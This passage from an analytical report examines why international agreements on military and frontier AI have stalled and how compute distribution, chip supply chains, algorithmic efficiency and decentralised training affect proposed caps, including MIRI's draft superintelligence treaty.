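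The review conference in November had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the proposal through the week. (Løvold works for Lex International and favours a treaty.)

| Stage | What the expert group would do next |
| --- | --- |
| Draft from October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or one or more "instruments" |
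| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, legal status undecided |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegates suspected a two-level game like the one Putnam described, in which a negotiator who claims to have no authority to concede leaves the others to make the concessions.

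The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", given the consensus rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

### Majority votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty do much better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
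| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 |
| October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9 |

The first two rows come from *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), and the third comes from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China abstained in 2023 and 2024.

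These resolutions aren't binding. The 2026 resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations", which sent the question back to a forum where opponents had a veto. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes the Assembly as a place to apply moral and political pressure. There is little sign that this pressure moved the United States, which voted against the third resolution after not opposing the first two.

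The majority could also write its own treaty, as 122 states did with nuclear weapons in 2017. Campaigners have suggested this since at least 2021, citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The CCW's parties failed to agree to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, so Canada led separate talks that produced a ban the next year. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can therefore fail to restrain them and also lose members.

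### The AI summits

The summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain deal with civilian AI. Governments sign declarations at these summits, and any government can refuse to sign without stopping the others.

| Summit | Countries signing | United States | China | Emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Risks from the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | Signed both | Signed neither | Safety, including thresholds for severe risks |
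| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 to 89 | Signed | Signed | Spreading the benefits |

The European Union also signed all of these declarations, none of which is legally binding. The number of New Delhi signatories rose over time. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) later counted 89 countries and the EU. Russia signed too, according to ThePrint (2026).

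The declarations focused less on danger as more countries signed. The Bletchley text warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from hazards to benefits. But several governments had also changed, as had the host, which sets the agenda. Britain wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models, while India wanted wider access to AI.

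The size of the group does not predict who signs, either. The United States signed with 27 other countries, refused in Paris, where about 60 signed, and signed again with more than 80. China refused at Seoul, where the groups were smallest. Natorski attributes the American and British refusals in Paris to the references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, so both governments objected to the text rather than to the other signatories.

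The most specific promise at any of these summits came from 16 AI companies, which said in Seoul that they would set risk thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Their promise was also voluntary, as were the commitments companies made in New Delhi.

India also used the New Delhi summit to join a much smaller group, Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel (Fortune, 2026). The alliance's supply chains were meant to counter China, so including China would have defeated their purpose.

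### Military AI and the Council of Europe

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, called REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. An article on Newswav, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, argues that their refusal made other countries more hesitant. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since a less scrupulous enemy could exploit any limits they placed on their own forces.

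The United States had also launched a declaration on military AI in 2023, open to any state that accepted the text. It had 47 endorsements in its first year and 58 by the end of 2024. Washington wrote the text before seeking endorsements, so other states had no conference at which to weaken it, but it contained only political promises.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, produced a binding treaty on AI. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

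The talks involved 57 states, more than the Bletchley summit, yet they produced a binding text, partly because the negotiators demanded less. The convention leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It binds public authorities directly, but each party can choose how to deal with private companies, including AI developers. Natorski also notes that the most sensitive bargaining took place in private at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public.

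China and Russia did not help write the convention. Their absence removed two likely objectors, but the United States took part and pressed for weaker obligations on companies.

### Would a smaller forum have produced stronger rules?

Under consensus, a text can be no stronger than the least willing state will accept. Suppose each state's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, independently of the others. The strongest text that every state can accept then averages 3.3 with two states, 1.7 with five and 0.08 with 128. This holds even if states are honest about their limits, so it is a different problem from the vetoes under private information discussed earlier.

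But if the United States and Russia are the two least willing of the 128 states, an agreement between them alone would be as weak as one among all 128, because excluding the other 126 would remove the supporters of strong rules without removing the objectors.

The past few years fit this second case better. Russia voted against all three General Assembly resolutions, although it had no veto to protect there and the resolutions could not bind it. The United States opposed the third and declined to endorse the REAIM declaration, which was also non-binding. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* adds that the United States promised dominance in autonomous weapons in its 2025 National Security Strategy.

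The clearest evidence is that Washington was reconsidering similar rules at home, where it did not need to satisfy any other government. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has several provisions similar to those that the American and Russian lawyers deleted in Geneva. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and the government had not published the new version by late September, according to Xinhua.

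That same week, while the talks in Geneva were stalling, Trump and Xi reached an understanding at a smaller meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military AI decisions. But their agreement was vague, whereas the provision removed in Geneva in September would have specified that humans review targets before an attack.

The large number of parties probably did some harm of its own. Løvold describes only Russia as holding out against the version from 2:00 on Saturday morning, so the last cuts may have been made to gain one more signature. India and Turkey might also have blocked a strong text if the United States and Russia had accepted it. India voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. A state that agrees with a more powerful objector doesn't need to use its own veto, so nobody knows how many of the 128 would have used theirs.

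The number of seats also overstates how many states are negotiating. Natorski's study starts from the observation that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main international work on AI governance. It finds that middle powers, including Canada, Britain, France, South Korea and the Netherlands, led many of the new initiatives, while Russia, Iran and a few others resisted international rules and many UN members were indifferent. At REAIM, the Dutch and Korean hosts prepared the texts. If a handful of states do most of the bargaining, the difficulty of coordinating 128 delegations can't be the main reason for weak results.

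### What large forums do well

The September text gives governments an agreed description of what they would be regulating, which any later treaty will need. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. A few states could take the text to another forum without settling the definition again.

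Scientific assessment also benefits from wide participation, because governments are more likely to trust findings that their own experts have reviewed. The countries at Bletchley commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. In August that year, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

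The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American refusal could ruin a cap on frontier models but could not stop a panel from reviewing evidence. It might still leave the panel short of evidence, since American companies hold much of the information about the most capable models.

Large forums also give influence to states that build few of these systems but could suffer from them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva, and a Peruvian ambassador drafted the negotiating mandate. None of these countries would have taken part in talks between the United States and China. Their influence is limited, though, when a delegation of five has to check changes from ten lawyers in the middle of the night.

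Wide membership could make rules more legitimate, but it doesn't prevent states from dividing into rival camps. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one AI resolution from the United States and another from China, both without a vote. Each resolution led to a "Group of Friends". The United States and Morocco lead one, with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other, with about 80. According to Natorski, richer countries tend to gather around the American initiative and developing countries around the Chinese one.

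## How the spread of computing power changes the count

Most of the 128 parties to the weapons talks in Geneva could not train a leading AI model, and a cap on AI development can work without states that are unable to break it. The number of states that could break it depends largely on compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips do. The count ranges from two states to more than thirty, depending on whether it is based on where the chips are located, where the companies that own them are from, or where they are made, which can be three different countries.

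| States that | Number |
| --- | --- |
| host a public cloud site with AI chips | 33 |
| host a public cloud site with chips suited to training | 24 |
| have companies that own a large share of the world's AI chips | 2 |
| control a step in chip production that others can't easily replace | about 5 |
| have developers near the frontier | 2 |

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The figures for cloud sites come from a census in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), which checked what nine large American, Chinese and European providers offer. It counted "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres whose capacity customers can rent. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. Of those 132, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union and 57 elsewhere.

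This method finds which types of chip a region offers but not how many, as the OECD notes in *The geography of AI compute*. Compute is far more concentrated than cloud regions. The United States has a fifth of the regions, but *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts its share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. The American share is also growing, as the United States obtained 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on Epoch's data by the Taiwanese site Yam News. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were slower on average.

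Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Some of these companies' computing power is abroad. American companies run 87 of the 132 AI cloud regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones are in other countries. By the same arithmetic, Chinese companies run at least 17 regions outside China.

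Suppose an American company owns a large data centre in a country that has not signed a cap on training. Washington can order the company to comply, but the host's signature still matters because the host controls who enters the building and could seize the chips. If the host signs and the United States doesn't, the host can send inspectors or cut off the power, but the company can move the work to another country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare 47 countries and territories and warn that neither where a company is headquartered nor where it operates proves that a government has control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four.

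### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

The largest test of this overlap is in the Gulf. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the first 200 megawatts were on track for 2026. Perera writes in *The Sovereign AI Stack* that the Saudi state-owned company Humain and Nvidia are aiming for up to 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia.

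These amounts are large even for leading developers. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to the processing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same ratio, the first phase of Stargate UAE would have the processing power of about 180,000 H100s.

Training runs are measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. If each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed at the 16-bit precision common in training, the first phase could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 80 days. Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025, is estimated to have used a run of about that size.

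The United Arab Emirates would therefore be a potential spoiler if it alone controlled the site, but it doesn't. One condition of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 was that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms, and G42 still needs American permission for its chips. Washington could probably enforce a cap there as long as the Emirates wanted more chips. But chips already delivered would keep working if the two countries fell out, so a treaty would be safer if the Emirates signed it.

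If a treaty set a compute limit for each country, China might also insist that a site full of American chips, built partly by an American company, should count against the American limit. Moscow made a similar demand about British and French nuclear weapons, and that dispute helped delay the INF Treaty.

Some sites involve even more governments. Pacific Forum describes a data centre in Malaysia developed by the Malaysian company YTL and the Chinese company GDS. It uses Nvidia's chips, and its customers include Sea, a Singaporean company with some Chinese owners. Malaysia controls the territory, the United States controls the supply of chips, and China and Singapore each have some authority over a company involved. When Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in April 2026, it left out Chinese companies that rented chips abroad because this was generally legal. The United States did not restrict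 such renting until November.

### Who could train near the frontier

A company can use chips it does not own. The five American developers below were probably the world's largest users at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
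| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. A register of owners would list the site under SpaceX, although Anthropic would decide what to train there.

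The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that most of the rest runs smaller companies' models, downloadable models and systems such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The owners of this hardware could switch some of it to training large models, so more organisations could approach the frontier than do now.

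Almost all of those now trying are in the United States and China. Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute that went into frontier models. Advocates of an early deal count about two dozen laboratories, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, names three American and six Chinese companies among them.

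The level of the cap matters as much as the distribution of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price and the speed assumed above, a developer would need about 290 chips, costing $9 million, to finish a 10²⁴ run in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take 145,000 chips and $4.5 billion, before paying for buildings or electricity. Thousands of organisations could afford the smaller sum, but few outside the United States and China could afford the larger one, so a strict cap has many more potential violators than a loose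 one.

### How long a two-party deal might last

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up "likely in a couple of years". Both estimates are of the time others would need to reach the existing frontier, and Scher and colleagues said it was unclear how far that frontier was from superintelligence.

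The six-month estimate now looks too long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best Chinese model, open or closed, was therefore at most 93 days behind on this measure.

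Other measures give a slightly longer lag between closed and open models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cited an Epoch estimate of four months. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

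That extrapolation is doubtful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different years by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Followers also learn from leaders by copying their published methods or training on their outputs, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer than the published one.

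The lag that matters most to a two-party deal is the one between the two parties and everyone else, which none of these figures measures. Open-weight models shorten that lag. A company in a third country can download a model three months behind the frontier and build on it, instead of redoing the work of the past several years.

How long the deal would last then depends on how fast the outsider moves and how far it is from building the dangerous system. Suppose the outsider starts three months behind the leaders, who at their usual pace would need some number of months to build that system. The table gives the time until the outsider builds it.

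| Dangerous system's distance beyond the frontier | Outsider at half the leaders' pace | At a quarter | At a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the frontier already | 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 3 years | 7.5 years |
| 12 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 12.5 years |

The "couple of years" figure would fit an outsider that worked at an eighth of the leaders' pace and only had to match them. If the dangerous system were a year of the leaders' progress further on, the same outsider would need another eight years, or ten in total.

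The outsider's pace would depend heavily on its chips. The world's companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If about 18% went to countries other than the United States and China, those countries had around 3.6 million, twice what OpenAI used. But the chips are spread over dozens of countries, and American companies run many of them. Governments that want independence from both powers could pool their chips. *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends pooling compute so that other states can back up their own AI rules without building a complete industry. If the pool were large enough to make those states independent, it might also make them potential spoilers.

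Before an outsider caught up, the two founders could recruit other states and restrict those states' supply of chips. A two-party deal that would last five years without these measures could therefore be useful, but one that would last six months would leave little time for them.

### When the same capability takes less compute

A cap also weakens as developers learn to get more from the same chips. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and 10²² after a little more than four.

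Their draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s outside its monitoring system. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need almost five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of progress, they could train an equally capable model in 67 days, or in 18 days once the requirement had fallen to 10²² FLOP. Training at 8-bit precision could halve these times. At first, a violator would need hundreds of chips to complete the forbidden run in a few months, but by the third year half a million dollars of equipment would be enough.

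Newer research supports a range of rates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year on average. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on many tests and found a rate that was faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The table shows how much the rate matters, with sixfold a year as an illustrative high value.

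| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 times | 9.4 × 10²² | 170 days | 5.8 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days | 2.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues also found that most of the gain came from improvements that work best at large scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Someone with 16 chips might therefore benefit less from new methods than these averages suggest.

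A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is also well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the first years of a treaty, then, a violator with 16 chips could produce only a model weaker than those already available. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would take almost ten years before 10²² FLOP could match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. If it fell sixfold each year, it would take six. This is a serious problem for a ban meant to last decades but a small one for a pause of two or three years.

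Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another advance of that size could bring the compute needed below a treaty's limits before the parties could lower them. Their draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient methods as well as the size of training runs. The research restriction would slow the fall in compute needs only if states without large data centres enforced it too, because researchers can test many ideas on small machines.

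As breaking the cap takes less computing power, the agreement therefore needs cooperation from more states, even if no chips are transferred. While it takes a large data centre, the parties need cooperation only from the few countries that have one, but once 16 chips are enough, they need nearly every country with a university or a technology company to enforce the rules.

### Training across many sites

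Chips in different places can also train one model together, which might let developers get around a limit on the size of any single site. Companies already do this within their own networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 on chips in several data centres linked by fast private connections.

A company that controls all the sites used for a training run is still a single actor, and its home government can order it to stop. If the sites are in different countries, each host government can also shut down the part of the run on its territory, which can make the project easier to interrupt. Spreading the work across sites can also make the project harder for inspectors to find.

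When independent owners of chips train a model together over the internet, there may be no single government with authority over most of them. In 2024 a company called Prime Intellect used up to 14 groups of chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave the run, and called it the largest of its kind. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the 10²⁴ limit.

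The Covenant run used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which was already eight months old by then. The compute record for internet runs grew about eightfold in the 16 months between the two examples, or nearly fivefold a year. Compute for the largest conventional runs has grown at a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, so these two examples are no evidence that volunteers are catching up.

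Communication is the main technical obstacle. In an ordinary data centre, chips combine their results after every training step, and a step may take only seconds. For a 72-billion-parameter model, one full exchange is about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would take 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Chips that waited for this after each step would be idle nearly all the time.

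Researchers get around the delay by letting each site train alone for a while before sharing its results. Google DeepMind tested one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023 with eight groups of chips. It matched normal training while communicating 500 times less. Compressing the results reduces communication further. But these methods generally become less efficient as the number of sites grows, and each site normally needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes between them, can handle about 80 billion parameters. Larger models have to be split between sites, which then need to exchange data much more often.

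These limits would matter less under a low cap. If no time were lost to communication, five owners with 16 H100s each could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a year. None of the five would be a spoiler alone, and each could be in a different country. Even on the same unrealistic assumption, completing a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year would take about 2,500 such owners, and an organiser could hardly recruit that many without attracting attention. Decentralised training is therefore a much greater threat to a cap set well below the frontier than to one near it.

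### Rising costs and scarce chips

The cost of staying at the frontier has the opposite effect. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. In an example from Epoch's newsletter, two developers that start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world total would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

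This could reduce the number of companies in the race, but it protects a treaty less than it seems to. Suppose the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold. The leaders' effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows twelvefold a year, while that of a developer that buys no more chips grows only threefold. The second developer falls further behind each year, but after five years it can build a model that would have required 243 times as much compute as it has if built at the start.

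High costs therefore limit how many developers can lead, but not how many can eventually reach a fixed level of danger. A cap makes this difference more important because it stops the leaders while developers outside it keep improving. If the treaty is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, a developer matters as soon as it is able to build one, even if that is long after the leaders could. Such a distant follower would hardly matter if the treaty were meant to keep rivals from gaining an economic lead.

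The leaders' spending can't grow at this rate indefinitely either. Investment in AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world output. Once the top companies use most of the world's chips, their growth will depend on how quickly factories can make more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is slower than OpenAI's recent growth. If the leaders' growth slowed, others would find it easier to keep up with them.

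The supply of chips restrains outsiders more directly. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, and Haver Analytics notes that the world depends heavily on Taiwanese manufacturers, above all TSMC, to make them. American companies design most of the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. Cutting off any one of these steps can stop production, so a treaty can keep new chips from an outsider without controlling every step.

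China is not yet an alternative supplier. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An outsider that lost access to American and Taiwanese chips would have few other places to buy chips.

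China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state and would probably refuse to sign a treaty alongside it. Taiwan could join without being called a state, as it did in 2002 when it entered the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", with China already a member. The United States could also apply its export rules to TSMC, which wouldn't require Taiwan's signature. But either way, a treaty between the United States and China would rely on a government whose territory China claims.

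Restricting supply works slowly, because outsiders keep the chips they already have and some new ones would leak to them. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. An outsider with about a fifth of those 660,000 could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over 100 days.

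Smuggling also involves countries that neither make chips nor develop leading models. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A treaty that depends on controlling chip supply would therefore need customs officers in countries like Malaysia to enforce it, whether or not those countries' governments helped write it.

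## Proposals that start from different founding groups

A few states can write a cap on AI development, even if it needs help from dozens. Researchers have proposed agreements with different founding groups. One would start with the United States and China and ban work towards superintelligence. Another would start with middle powers, meaning states that have substantial economic or technical strength but are not at the AI frontier. A third, simpler proposal is a treaty between the United States and China that would restrict development only once AI came close to being dangerous.

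### Two founders and two vetoes

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, would halt work towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, possibly decades from now. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
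| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at monitored sites |

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would track chips, monitor training and adjust the limits as AI changed, but either Council member could veto its actions. In urgent cases, the body's head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

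Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join but very few to have a vote, because an agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties have to approve each change. The other parties could report suspected cheating, request inspections, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. Ordinary members would have less control than under the Partial Test Ban, where an amendment also needs a majority of all parties.

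The draft's fifteen articles contain no procedure for joining and no minimum participation rule. They also include no process for giving a state a seat on the Council, although Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development may be included. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so either founder could keep a third state off the Council.

A party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A party that disliked a later amendment would therefore have to accept it or give up most of its AI industry.

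These terms would be much harder to enforce against a founder. If the United States withdrew and kept its chips, the remaining parties would have to threaten a nuclear-armed superpower. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

### How the ban would treat outsiders

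Under the agreement, a country would have to join to have a normal AI industry. Parties could buy AI chips and run large clusters under supervision. The technical body would normally refuse sales of AI chips to outsiders, who would also need its approval to buy any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Those chips include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so staying out could harm a country far beyond its AI companies.

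MIRI describes further incentives in a post about partial adoption. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, which could otherwise undercut companies that had to follow the rules.

If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. They would have to limit harm to civilians, explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Any party with credible evidence could act, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

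Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack had broken the rules. This matters for Taiwan, which Scher and colleagues suggest could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China accused a Taiwanese factory of making unmonitored chips and attacked it, the other parties would have promised not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation, so the United States would probably insist on different wording.

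### Whether partial membership is enough

MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The case is strongest for factories, because if the United States, China and their close allies joined, an outsider would have to reproduce a supply chain that even China is struggling to copy. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors there would check for forbidden training.

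Chips that outsiders already own are a harder problem. MIRI expects them to wear out or become obsolete. But if an outsider lost a fifth of its chips each year while the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third, its effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year (0.8 × 3). Losing chips at that rate would reduce its effective compute only if efficiency improved by less than 25% a year.

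The coalition might also miss a violation of its cap if the cluster were hidden in a country where it had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

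Such a run would be too small to match today's leading models. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the compute required fell by a factor of three each year.

| Size of hidden cluster | Starting now | Starting in three years | Starting in five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 H100s | 40 years | 18 months | 2 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 4 years | 54 days | 6 days |

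Chip controls could therefore contain most outsiders for a few years, even if some clusters stayed hidden. After that, the coalition would depend on its restrictions on research. The draft forbids parties to fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research. MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states and pay some of them to do safer work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to track, but MIRI acknowledges that an outsider could gain a lot from recruiting even a handful.

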